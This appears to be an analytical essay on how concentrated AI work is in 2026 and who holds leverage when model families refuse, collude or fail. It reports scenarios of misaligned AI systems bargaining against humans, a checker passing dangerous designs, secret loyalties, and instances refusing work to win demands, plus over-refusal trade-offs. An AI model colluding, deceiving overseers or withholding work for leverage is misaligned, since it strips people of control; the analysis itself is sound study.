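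Competing model families are a better check against a refusal to work than against an attack. Suppose there are five families, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of behaving well. The chance that at least one behaves well is 99.97 percent, but the chance that at least one behaves badly is 67 percent. More families therefore make it easier to replace a refused service, which takes only one willing family, but they also make an attack that defenders can't stop more likely, since one bad family is enough. Those who favor many AIs accept this and say their case depends on defense being about as easy as attack. Critics also worry that competition will favor systems that put growth ahead of the goals people gave them, so that a group of mostly well-behaved AIs gets worse over time.

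Even against a refusal, one willing family may not be able to do enough of the work. If each of the five families does 20 percent of the work and can increase its output by half, a single family that keeps working can do 30 percent. The ability to switch families is therefore a much stronger check when one family refuses than when four do, and it depends on the families deciding separately, without colluding or sharing the same faults. It also doesn't keep shares small. Switching requires several strong families, so something else in the market has to sustain them.

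### The cost of choosing the same model

Buyers themselves may reduce that diversity. Each buyer gains by choosing the best model for its own work, but everyone who relies on the same model shares the drawbacks of depending on it.

Suppose 60 of 100 equal firms use the leading family, and the other 40 are spread over small suppliers that can take on 50 percent more work. If the leader stops, the small suppliers can serve 20 of its customers, and the other 40 are left without AI work. Now suppose one of the firms using a small supplier could earn an extra $10,000 a year by moving to the leader. The leader has a 1 percent chance of stopping in a given year, and a firm left without AI work would lose $1 million. After the move, 61 firms use the leader. The small suppliers have lost a customer and the capacity that served it, so they can take on only 19.5 firms if the leader stops, leaving 41.5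 without AI work. The firm that moved has a 68 percent chance of being among them, which costs it about $6,800 a year on average. Moving still leaves it $3,200 a year better off, so it moves.

The move also strands 1.5 more firms than before, including the one that moved. The expected loss across all 100 firms rises by $15,000 a year, for a gain of $10,000. The newcomer bears only part of that added loss, and the leader's other 60 customers bear the remaining $8,200. Although each firm acts sensibly and is free to leave, together they end up more dependent on one family than they would choose to be.

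Price competition makes this worse in one respect. A supplier that kept half its chips idle for emergencies would have to charge more than its rivals and would lose customers who buy on price. Very large buyers have more reason to pay for spare capacity because they bear more of the loss. But even the top 1 percent of Ramp's customers are about 850 separate firms. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so many of them probably want the same model at the same time.

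## The case that a mix of vendors gives little protection

Suppose buyers avoided that trap and spread their work evenly over five model families. Some people think this would protect them much less than it seems to, because protection depends on whether the other four would keep working when one stopped, not on the number of vendors.

Using several vendors gives much less protection if one cause can make all their models fail. If each of five model families has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year and the failures are independent, all five fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. If a tenth of each family's risk comes from a cause that hits every family at once, all five fail together about once in a thousand years. Adding five more vendors exposed to the same cause would not change that figure.

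Rival AI systems could stop working at the same time because they had made a deal, or because one event disabled them all. People might also lose influence to AI systems that never stop working.

### Bargains between rival systems

AI systems with different goals may still prefer bargaining to fighting, and they may leave people out of the bargain. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined 20 superintelligences, systems far more capable than people, each with its own goals. He thought the natural outcome was that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". A bargain is of little use unless each side can tell whether the other will keep it. Systems that can reason reliably about one another's code might be able to check this, but people could not.

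In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and a second AI checks the designs for danger. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, which it can do without knowing the checker's goal. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gets more paperclips by passing a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky excludes human-level systems from this argument, so it is not a reason to expect such deals between the models that companies sell today.

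For AI work, the headroom formula shows how much a deal between model families to stop together would add to the shortfall. Suppose two families do 40 percent of the work each, small suppliers do the other 20 percent, and everyone can expand by half. If one large family stops, the rest can do 90 percent of the work. If both stop, the rest can do 30 percent, so the deal raises the shortfall from 10 percent to 70 percent. The second family's provider would strongly oppose the deal because it would be turning away the first family's customers, but its model instances might not care about the lost revenue.

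In both endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems from rival countries make a deal. In the ending where the United States races ahead, the leading American and Chinese systems have somewhat different goals, and neither has the goals its makers intended. In 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. The next year the two governments sign a peace treaty and replace both systems with a jointly designed successor. The successor is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it carries out a compromise between the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

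In the ending of *AI 2027* where the United States slows down, the American system is loyal. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts it, admits that it doesn't care about China, and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. The American system reports the conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy treaty. Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce their terms, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries gradually switch to the new chips, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. In this story, the existence of a rival system doesn't help the Chinese government, and the Americans do well because their own system is loyal.

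*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario written with the same group, gives the leading American company two domestic rivals only a month behind. This competition helps, because when evidence mounts that the leader's model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, the government can shut it down and move most of the company's computing power to a rival whose model looks more trustworthy. Agent-4 then offers itself to countries that have no comparable model, and more than a dozen begin using it. The story still ends in a bargain in which the Chinese system gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the loyal model keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

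These stories show what their writers find plausible. *AI 2027* says its writers aren't particularly attached to the one they chose. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, is less pessimistic. It expects AIs to take a hard-to-predict amount of time to adopt anything like a single shared goal, and it says people may have enough bargaining power to get some of their own values included. But the blogger is "quite nervous" because this is hard to analyze.

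### Whether collusion would hold

Eric Drexler has long objected to the picture of advanced AI as a few minds with plans of their own, which *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) traced to an idealized model of human decision makers. He has since argued that people could use even superintelligent systems without the systems colluding, because collusion is fragile and gets harder as the systems become more numerous and diverse. Every participant has to expect the others to keep to the plan. If each one independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, a plot between two systems would be exposed about 10 percent of the time, and a plot among twenty about 64 percent of the time.

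Critics reply that copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other, so twenty copies would not count as twenty participants. This is consistent with Drexler's claim, which is only that some arrangements prevent collusion. Some who find him convincing add that doing so would take careful design and a large group, and that two very capable systems set against each other in a debate would probably still collude.

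This makes a mix of vendors more valuable, because models from different makers are more likely to differ than copies of one model are. But unlike in a designed group, nobody in a market picks the dental firm's suppliers for their differences or limits what its agents can tell other firms' agents.

An older objection is that the number of systems may not stay fixed. In a May 2003 letter to Drexler, which later appeared on a mailing list in the thread *One or more AIs??*, a correspondent wrote that the line between groups and individuals is sharp in human life because human minds can't merge, and that this is a special case. The jointly designed successor in *AI 2027* is a merger of AI systems, and once it exists, the number of vendors there were before no longer matters.

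Owners can also replace an AI that works against them, as long as they notice the problem and have a substitute that isn't colluding with it. Paul Christiano, who studies how to align AI systems with people's intentions, doubts that this will keep working. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he argued, people would have no other options, and the AIs could stop them from reversing the change. Companies in 2026 are far from that point, since nearly half of those in VentureBeat's survey had swapped the model in a working system within a year.

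### Whether many systems are safer than one

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligences are safer than one. Suppose a tenth of new superintelligences share humanity's values. If a single one defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in world politics. The philosophers' main worry is lasting conflict, in which people could die as bystanders.

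Five model families are a small population, though. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of sharing human values, there is a 59 percent chance that none does. With twenty families that falls to 12 percent, but only if adding families doesn't lower each one's chance. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, agreed with a questioner that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labor goes into each deployment. If spreading that labor over twenty families cut each one's chance from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, the chance that at least one shared human values would be 40 percent, compared with 41 percent for the original five.

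There is also the matter of whether many systems would remain many. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first powerful system will want to disable its rivals. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the next system trails behind. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare and the rival is 30 days behind. If the rival needs 40 days to build a defense, it is ready on day 70 and loses. If it needs 20 days, it is ready on day 50 and survives. The time a system takes to become powerful drops out, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

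The philosophers argue provisionally that attacks will be quick compared with both defenses and lags, which favors a single winner. Part of their evidence comes from cybersecurity. When budgets are small, an attacker needs to find only one hole, and the defender probably won't have found the same one. The philosophers prefer a world of many systems, but their own model gives reasons to doubt that it would last.

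### Failing together without a deal

Models from rival vendors could also fail at the same time without coordinating. Developers keep whatever models score well in training, and Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a system that mainly seeks influence will also score well, because good scores are a way to get influence. Such systems might make themselves useful for years. But once so much depends on automation that people could not recover from a widespread failure, the systems may gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

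Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a period of stress, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, and their errors push others into situations unlike anything in their training, so those go wrong too. Nobody has to plan this. Suppose an attack corrupts the dental firm's bank records. The invoicing agent sends late notices to thousands of dentists who have already paid. The phone agent, from a second vendor, issues refunds to calm the callers. The cash management agent, from a third, sees the balance falling and stops paying suppliers. Each agent responds sensibly to the information it has, and using three vendors hasn't contained the damage.

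Developers may also share weak points. They increasingly combine several alignment techniques, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai point out that the success of this strategy depends on how much the techniques fail under the same conditions. Five developers who use the same combination all have this problem, though how similarly their models behave has to be measured.

In a comment on Christiano's post, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied by citing China's Warlord Era, when many commanders seized power at around the same time without strong coordination. Ngo thought the outcome depended on whether the systems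 that would gain from a catastrophe could coordinate against the rest. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. A wide mix of vendors should therefore help, at least while each vendor remains small.

Another reader who returned to the post later complained that it doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. This seems the most serious weakness, because the post leaves open what would turn a bad week in which every agent misbehaves into a permanent loss of control. Christiano himself said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

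### Losing influence while everything works

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without any deal or failure. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending, which depends mostly on wages, makes up about 70 percent. If AI does the work, people lose that income and the ability to threaten a strike. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets its AI decide, so each firm hands over more decisions than it would like.

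Competition between vendors speeds this up. Suppose the dental firm's 20 support staff threaten to strike. If only one vendor had a model that could do their jobs, it could charge nearly as much as the staff cost, and the firm might prefer to settle. With five such vendors, the price falls toward the cost of running the model, and the firm can replace the staff cheaply. In Emerson's terms, the firm then depends less on its staff and not much on any one vendor, so the staff lose their leverage without any AI system gaining it.

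People could stay comfortable through all this, living on shares or public payments while having less and less say. In a worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Replacing one AI with another doesn't help, because no particular AI is misbehaving and AI would still be doing the work. A more promising objection is that people would still own the AI companies, so influence would move from workers to owners and stay in human hands. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work may become too fast, large and complex for anybody to oversee, including the owners. Much of their argument depends on this prediction about future systems.

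One part of their account does bear on AI systems' leverage. When firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it, so they can't hand the work back to people if a model family stops. Once nobody knows how to do a task such as collecting late payments, and the work can't wait, a family becomes pivotal at a smaller share of AI work, however many vendors there are.

### Which of these is leverage

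Of these arguments, only the one about bargains can involve leverage for AI systems, and only if rival model families agree to stop work together. The AIs in the AI Futures Project's stories mostly don't do this. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally get their terms by threatening to use conventional and biological weapons, a threat that would work just as well if nobody needed their labor.

In Christiano's cascade, nobody makes a demand, so no concession could end it. It is a route to losing control, but a shock could give leverage to the suppliers still running. If five families share the work equally and each can do 50 percent more than its share, any four can do 120 percent of the work, so none is pivotal. If a shock disables two, the other three can do only 90 percent, so each becomes pivotal.

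People can also lose control through gradual disempowerment, which takes away their leverage. Adding vendors makes each AI supplier easier to replace, as the dental firm wants, but it also makes the firm's own staff easier to replace.

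## The case that the leverage belongs to owners and governments

Some people expect the leverage that the dental firm's staff lose to pass to the companies that own the models and to the governments that can give those companies orders. They see AI work as something owners and governments can withhold, like oil in an embargo, so they don't think the AI systems themselves would have leverage.

### Who can stop the work

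The dental firm could lose its AI work in three ways. The instances could refuse to do it. The provider could cut the firm off, raise the price beyond what the firm can pay, or alter the model. A government could order the provider to shut the model down, as one did in 2026. Each party's leverage depends on how long it could hold out and what it would lose by trying.

| Who withholds the work | How long they could keep it up | What they risk |
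|---|---|---|
| Instances, by refusing | Until the provider restores an earlier version, retrains the model or loads a different one | Retraining, retirement, closer monitoring |
| A provider, by cutting off, repricing or altering a model | As long as it can do without the revenue | Customers who never come back, lawsuits, government intervention |
| A state, by ordering a shutdown | As long as its courts and voters put up with it | Damage to its own firms, foreign customers who move to other suppliers |

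A provider can use its power without stopping its service, because it also writes the terms. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic's revised policy, which takes effect on November 12, 2026, forbids customers to use Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or charge. Anthropic has also clarified that Claude is unavailable to certain companies that owners in unsupported regions control, so a firm could suddenly lose access if its ownership changed. Anyone who runs potentially dangerous autonomous equipment with Claude must make sure that it stays safe if Claude disconnects.

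A government can probably hold out longest, since it doesn't depend on AI revenue. But its order binds only the companies and data centers under its authority, and the government can't recall open weights that people abroad have already downloaded. On Emerson's question of "over whom", a shutdown order gives a government leverage over the provider, and perhaps over other countries whose firms rely on that provider. The order would also hurt the dental firm, but it gives the government no leverage there because the government wants nothing from the firm. Governments can also pressure a provider without stopping its service, as the Pentagon did in March 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

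### Why the owner can outlast the model

A model's provider owns or rents the chips that its instances run on, and can change its weights. Human strikers, by contrast, can go home and live on their savings, and their employer can't edit their minds.

Suppose a model family earns its provider $50 million a day, and every copy of the newest version refuses to work. The provider loses $100 million in revenue during the two days it takes to restore the previous version. It then needs 60 days to retrain the newest version, and loses another $300 million because the older, less capable version earns 10 percent less. It therefore has no reason to grant any demand that would cost it more than $400 million. A provider that cut off its own customers would also lose $50 million a day, but it could choose when to start and end the stoppage.

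Concentration seems to help the owner here. In a market with many suppliers, some customers would leave for good during those two months. If one family did nearly all AI work, customers would have nowhere else to go, and the provider would get them back once it had fixed the model. The owner could therefore wait more comfortably, although the public would lose more. If the public lost enough, a government would probably step in, and people would still decide how to end the stoppage.

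### Workers who don't refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, goes further and describes how owners and rulers could use AI workers to seize a country. Like Anthropic, Forethought worries that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has held rulers back. It adds the workers who keep the economy running to that group.

Forethought describes three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which to obey when they conflict. AI systems could also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company might order its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next models, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them controlled weapons.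 Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. If AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, Forethought estimates, a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. These would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers, and they might answer to a handful of executives or officials.

Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is significantly higher if only one project develops leading AI, but still serious if several do. Even an institution that buys from several vendors can depend mostly on one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country's armed forces buy strategic advice from several AI providers, but most personnel use the best one. A group of officers hacks that system and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. There is little opposition because almost everyone consulted the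 same model.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that leaders of very large projects have had to persuade many people that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. With an AI workforce, leaders could skip that persuasion. Like Kulveit and colleagues, she expects strikes to lose their force, and she thinks uprisings would too.

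She also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may never become that capable, and competition may keep good models available to everyone. Most powerful people would lose out if one small group took over, so they have reason to resist. Leaders might also be afraid to attempt a coup with an AI that could turn on them, but by the same reasoning, a model that reliably does what its operator wants is a better tool for a coup. Some remedies only shift the danger from one group to another. Stricter government oversight of AI companies, for example, could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

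All three of Forethought's routes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the two that rely on loyalty also need armies and governments to deploy it widely. Forethought thought that training a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected would have been very difficult at the time, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to detect. The report is therefore weak evidence about who has leverage today. But it makes a good case that people whose refusal to cooperate used to matter would lose their leverage to whoever directs the AI, and the argument holds even if the AI wants nothing.

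### When the owner depends on the model

The provider has less leverage than the $400 million example suggests if the earlier version has the same disposition as the new one. The provider would then have no model to run while it retrained, and 60 days without revenue would cost it $3 billion. It might grant a much larger demand to avoid that loss.

The provider may also need the model to do the retraining, since AI companies now do much of their engineering with their own models. If losing the model stretched the work from 60 days to 180, the loss would rise to $9 billion. Emerson's account predicts this, since the owner's power over the model shrinks as the owner comes to depend on it. If a rival had a good enough model and were willing to rent it out, the provider could use it for the engineering and bring the loss back toward $3 billion. Concentration therefore gives the instances some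 leverage, because an owner without strong competitors has no comparable model to rent.

In a less visible version of this problem, a disposition that nobody ordered might spread from one generation of models to the next, as Forethought's secret loyalties would, if the models did most of the work on their successors and people checked little of it. Forethought accepts that a plotter might unwittingly use AI that was only pretending to be loyal. The coup could then succeed, and the AI could later take power for itself. When models refuse openly, though, the owner at least knows there is something to fix.

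Governments have the same weakness. A state whose tax office and hospitals run on one model family can still order that family shut down, but doing so would disrupt those services.

### Refusal as a safeguard

An owner's ability to retrain a model that refuses looks like good news as long as the owner can be trusted. If Forethought is right about coups, people may sometimes want a model to refuse and its owner to be unable to train the refusal away. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate power grab needs, and to refuse to help, in an attempt to restore the check that soldiers and officials used to provide.

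Anthropic forbids Claude to help with the most flagrant attempts to gain power illegitimately, whatever the instructions or arguments. In less obvious cases, it asks Claude to judge whether the power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it by methods widely seen as fair, such as winning an election, whether courts, voters or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic counts indefinitely postponing a required election as illegitimate. It also tells Claude to be suspicious of its own reasoning if it is persuaded that one group should gain outsized power.

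A model that applies these tests will make mistakes, and its wrong refusals could outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a country's officials make 10,000 requests a year that could be part of a power grab, and 10 of them are. A model that refuses 9 of the 10, and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the rest, turns down about 100 legitimate requests to stop 9 bad ones. If the model's family does a small share of AI work, these refusals matter little, because honest officials and plotters can both go elsewhere. If the family does most of the work, the same refusals could stop a coup, or prevent an elected government from postponing a vote for three weeks after a flood.

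Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent providers so that they don't depend on one model's judgment. Whether this helps depends on how much support a coup needs. Suppose each model family independently has a 10 percent chance of obeying an order to take part. If one family ran the whole force, the plotters would have a 10 percent chance of getting its help. If five families each ran a fifth and the plotters needed three of them, the chance would fall to about 0.9 percent. But if one family were enough, the chance would rise to 41 percent.

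History lends some support to the worse case. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Anthropic's absolute rule forbids Claude to join a power grab but doesn't direct it to prevent one. Four model families that followed such a rule might only stand aside, as the rest of the army did in those coups. Loyal commanders would still have to order the models to act.

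Someone also has to decide what the model will refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, compares Claude's permission to refuse with conscientious objection, which societies usually reserve for people with real moral commitments, such as soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic trains Claude on its own account of what is legitimate, whereas an army doesn't determine its soldiers' moral beliefs. A commentary in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objects to Anthropic calling its document for Claude a "constitution", because a constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule and this document isn't meant to do that.

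Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution. The 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the current one never uses the term "human rights". The version that Askell and colleagues published in January 2026 lists several Claude models as authors, though the company decides what Claude trains on. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi observed that the US Constitution gets part of its power from being hard to amend, but thought it much too early for Anthropic to make its own document that rigid. This is probably right while the company is still finding mistakes in the document. But a veto that Anthropic can edit protects people from Anthropic only as long as the company wants it to.

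Anthropic intends the refusal to apply to its own requests, but it also asks Claude not to resist retraining approved through the company's official processes. Claude no longer has to cooperate if someone steals its weights or a faction inside the company bypasses those processes. The refusal can therefore help prevent misuse by customers, thieves and rogue insiders, but Anthropic's leadership could remove it through official retraining. The company concedes that a model that always submitted to correction would be only as good as the people correcting it. It has internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and it hopes to make these easier for outsiders to trust.

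Removing the safeguard would still take work, some of which Anthropic wants Claude to refuse. Anthropic's list of illegitimate acts includes building hidden loyalties into AI systems, and Forethought recommends that every developer train its research models to refuse to do this. If Anthropic's engineers relied on Claude for most of their work, leaders who wanted a secretly loyal successor would have to find people, or another company's model, that would build it.

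## How concentrated AI work is in 2026

Whether another model family could take over a job depends partly on how much work each family already does. Nobody counts AI work directly, and which company is largest depends on which indirect measure researchers use. Anthropic is far ahead by business spending, DeepSeek by tokens processed on the best-known marketplace for models, and OpenAI by the number of firms that build their agents mainly on its platform.

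### Spending

According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report on business AI from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, Anthropic received 55 percent of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. An API is the channel through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model, so this spending includes the dental firm's invoicing agent but not its sales staff's ChatGPT subscriptions. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. The concentration index for 2026 is

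55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The other 5 percent of spending adds at most 25 points. The 2025 shares give 2,770 points, plus at most 144 for the companies outside the top three. The index was well above the 1,800 points that mark a highly concentrated market in both years, and it rose by at least 1,150 points from 2025 to 2026. The antitrust agencies' 100-point test for mergers doesn't apply, because Anthropic gained its share by selling more. For comparison, a merger of OpenAI and Google at their present shares would add 2 × 31 × 9 = 558 points, about half of that rise. The market was about as concentrated as one with 3.6 equal suppliers in 2025 and 2.5 in 2026.

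Anthropic receives 55 percent of spending, so if it stopped, its rivals would have to expand by 55/45, or 122 percent, to do all of its work. A year earlier, they would have had to expand by 67 percent. This probably overstates the difficulty, because rivals would have to process Claude's tokens, not match its revenue. If Claude cost twice as much per token as other models on average, it would account for only 38 percent of tokens, and rivals would have to expand by 61 percent.

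Menlo Ventures has an interest in Anthropic's success, and some other figures favor OpenAI, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, noted that spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, for the first time since February 2024. The index would still be 4,067 if Menlo Ventures had swapped the two companies' shares. Their combined share seems more certain. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also suggests that it is large, though the article covers only startups and so leaves out Google.

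By contrast, the academic paper *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combined OpenRouter data with Epoch AI's records and found that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The paper dates from March 2026, so it misses most of the year in which Menlo Ventures found the sharp rise. New makers could have spread the market out until then, and spending could later have concentrated on the two makers whose models ran agents best. The two estimates may also cover different buyers.

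Menlo Ventures estimated total business spending on deployed AI, including API spending, at $177 billion by September, up from $33 billion a year earlier. It estimated that the leading AI laboratories received 69 percent of that spending, up from 50 percent. The laboratories now sell finished products as well as models. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools, of which $24 billion went to the laboratories' coding agents, up from $1 billion the year before.

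### Tokens

Suppose the dental firm sends 80 million tokens of invoicing a month to a small open-weight model at $0.10 per million, and 20 million tokens of programming to a leading closed model at $5 per million. It pays $8 for the first and $100 for the second, so the open model accounts for 80 percent of the firm's tokens and 7 percent of its AI spending. Neither figure shows whether losing the open model or the closed one would hurt the firm more.

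Menlo Ventures reports that open-weight models account for 4 percent of API spending but 19 percent of usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier. If both figures cover the same purchases, a token from an open model costs about 18 percent as much as one from a closed model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger price gap between models of similar ability, with open models about 90 percent cheaper.

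Most public token counts come from OpenRouter, which publishes usage by model every week. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13 percent over the year, rising from a low of 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Demirer and colleagues also used OpenRouter's data but found that the open models' share stayed below 30 percent and had been falling since August 2025.

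Both studies were soon out of date. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), an analysis by a French business site, found that Chinese models passed American ones around March 19, 2026, stayed ahead, and had nearly two thirds of usage in July. DeepSeek rose from seventh among makers in March to first by June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, up from 7 trillion in the same week of 2025. DeepSeek's newest Flash model processed 65 trillion of them and its predecessor another 15.4 trillion, together 38 percent of the total. That share alone adds almost 1,500 points to the index, and DeepSeek now leads a market that had looked open to everyone a year earlier.

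Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that Claude Opus 5.5 processed 5 trillion of 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, or about 3 percent. Other Claude models add to that, but no plausible total comes near Anthropic's 55 percent share of API spending.

Much of the difference comes from who uses a router. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers and users of small apps, and more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. Creative role-play is one of the largest categories. The counts leave out direct purchases from the makers, what businesses buy through the big cloud companies, consumer apps, and models that firms run on their own machines. JDN noticed that OpenAI had never been the most used maker on OpenRouter, and thought OpenAI's customers mostly went to it directly.

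OpenRouter also handles a small share of spending. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated its revenue at an annual rate of $140 million in July. According to Demirer and colleagues, it charges customers a 5.5 percent fee when they buy credits. If most of the revenue comes from that fee, customers spend about $2.5 billion a year through it, less than 2 percent of the business spending that Menlo Ventures counted.

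Chinese models could have gained share on OpenRouter without users leaving American ones. Asplund found that total usage had nearly tripled since March, while revenue per token had fallen by about 60 percent. If Chinese open models went from a tenth of the tokens to half while the total tripled, usage of other models combined still grew by two thirds. Much of the new traffic may be work that nobody would have paid a leading model to do.

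Downloads give some evidence of how much people use open models outside marketplaces. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that cumulative downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025, and that the gap had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. But download counts are a poor measure of how much work each family does, because a developer may never use a model they download, and a hosting company may serve a million people from a single download.

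### Customers

Counting customers gives equal weight to a firm that spends $20 a month and one that spends $20 million. According to Ramp figures cited by the technology newsletter Big Technology, 55.9 percent of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, 43.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 84.4 percent, which is 28.5 points more than the share that paid for any AI, so at least 28.5 percent of businesses paid both companies. That is at least 65 percent of Anthropic's customers and 70 percent of OpenAI's.

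According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January, up from 8 percent a year earlier, and 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Each company lost only about 4 percent of its customers a month, so Anthropic grew mostly because OpenAI's customers added it as a second supplier.

Businesses seem to add open models in the same way. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4 percent of the businesses that paid for platforms serving open models in June also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Their median AI spend that month was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI.

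Marshall asked companies with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used to coordinate their AI agents, which is closer to measuring how much work each supplier does. Of the 162 that named one in August, 53 (33 percent) chose OpenAI's, 39 (24 percent) Google's and 18 (11 percent) Anthropic's. Even in a random sample of that size, OpenAI's share would be uncertain by about seven points either way, and this sample wasn't random because respondents volunteered. The leader has also changed as the sample changed, from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August.

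The survey shows that a platform's customer count can be a poor measure of how much companies rely on it. Of the 45 companies that used Anthropic's platform, only 17 made it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's. A company's platform doesn't determine whose models it uses, however. Google's cloud also sells Claude, for example, so a company that builds its agents with Google may run some of them on Anthropic's model.

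Google's position depends almost entirely on the measure. In January, 4.5 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Google for AI. Google has 9 percent of API spending by Menlo Ventures' estimate and 24 percent of main agent platforms in Marshall's survey. It claims that nearly 90 percent of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, according to Big Technology. All four figures could be accurate, since a company that gets Gemini with its office software may do most of its AI work with other companies' models.

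| Measure | Largest shares | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Business API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Subscriptions and consumers |
| OpenRouter tokens, one week in November (Yicai Global) | Two DeepSeek models 38% | Anything bought directly from makers or cloud companies |
| Businesses that pay, September (Big Technology) | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | How much each business buys |
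| Main agent platform, August (Marshall) | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Which models the agents run on |

Spending is probably the best of these measures for judging leverage, because a firm that pays a high price for a model usually has some reason not to use a cheaper one. It is still a rough guide, because habit and a few very large customers also affect spending.

### How firms divide their work

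Paying two suppliers protects a firm only if the firm gives both of them real work. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used a mix of models in early 2025. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But an app's mix could come from programmers who each use a single model. Fradkin also found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model took usage mainly from the previous Sonnet and not visibly from other makers' models.

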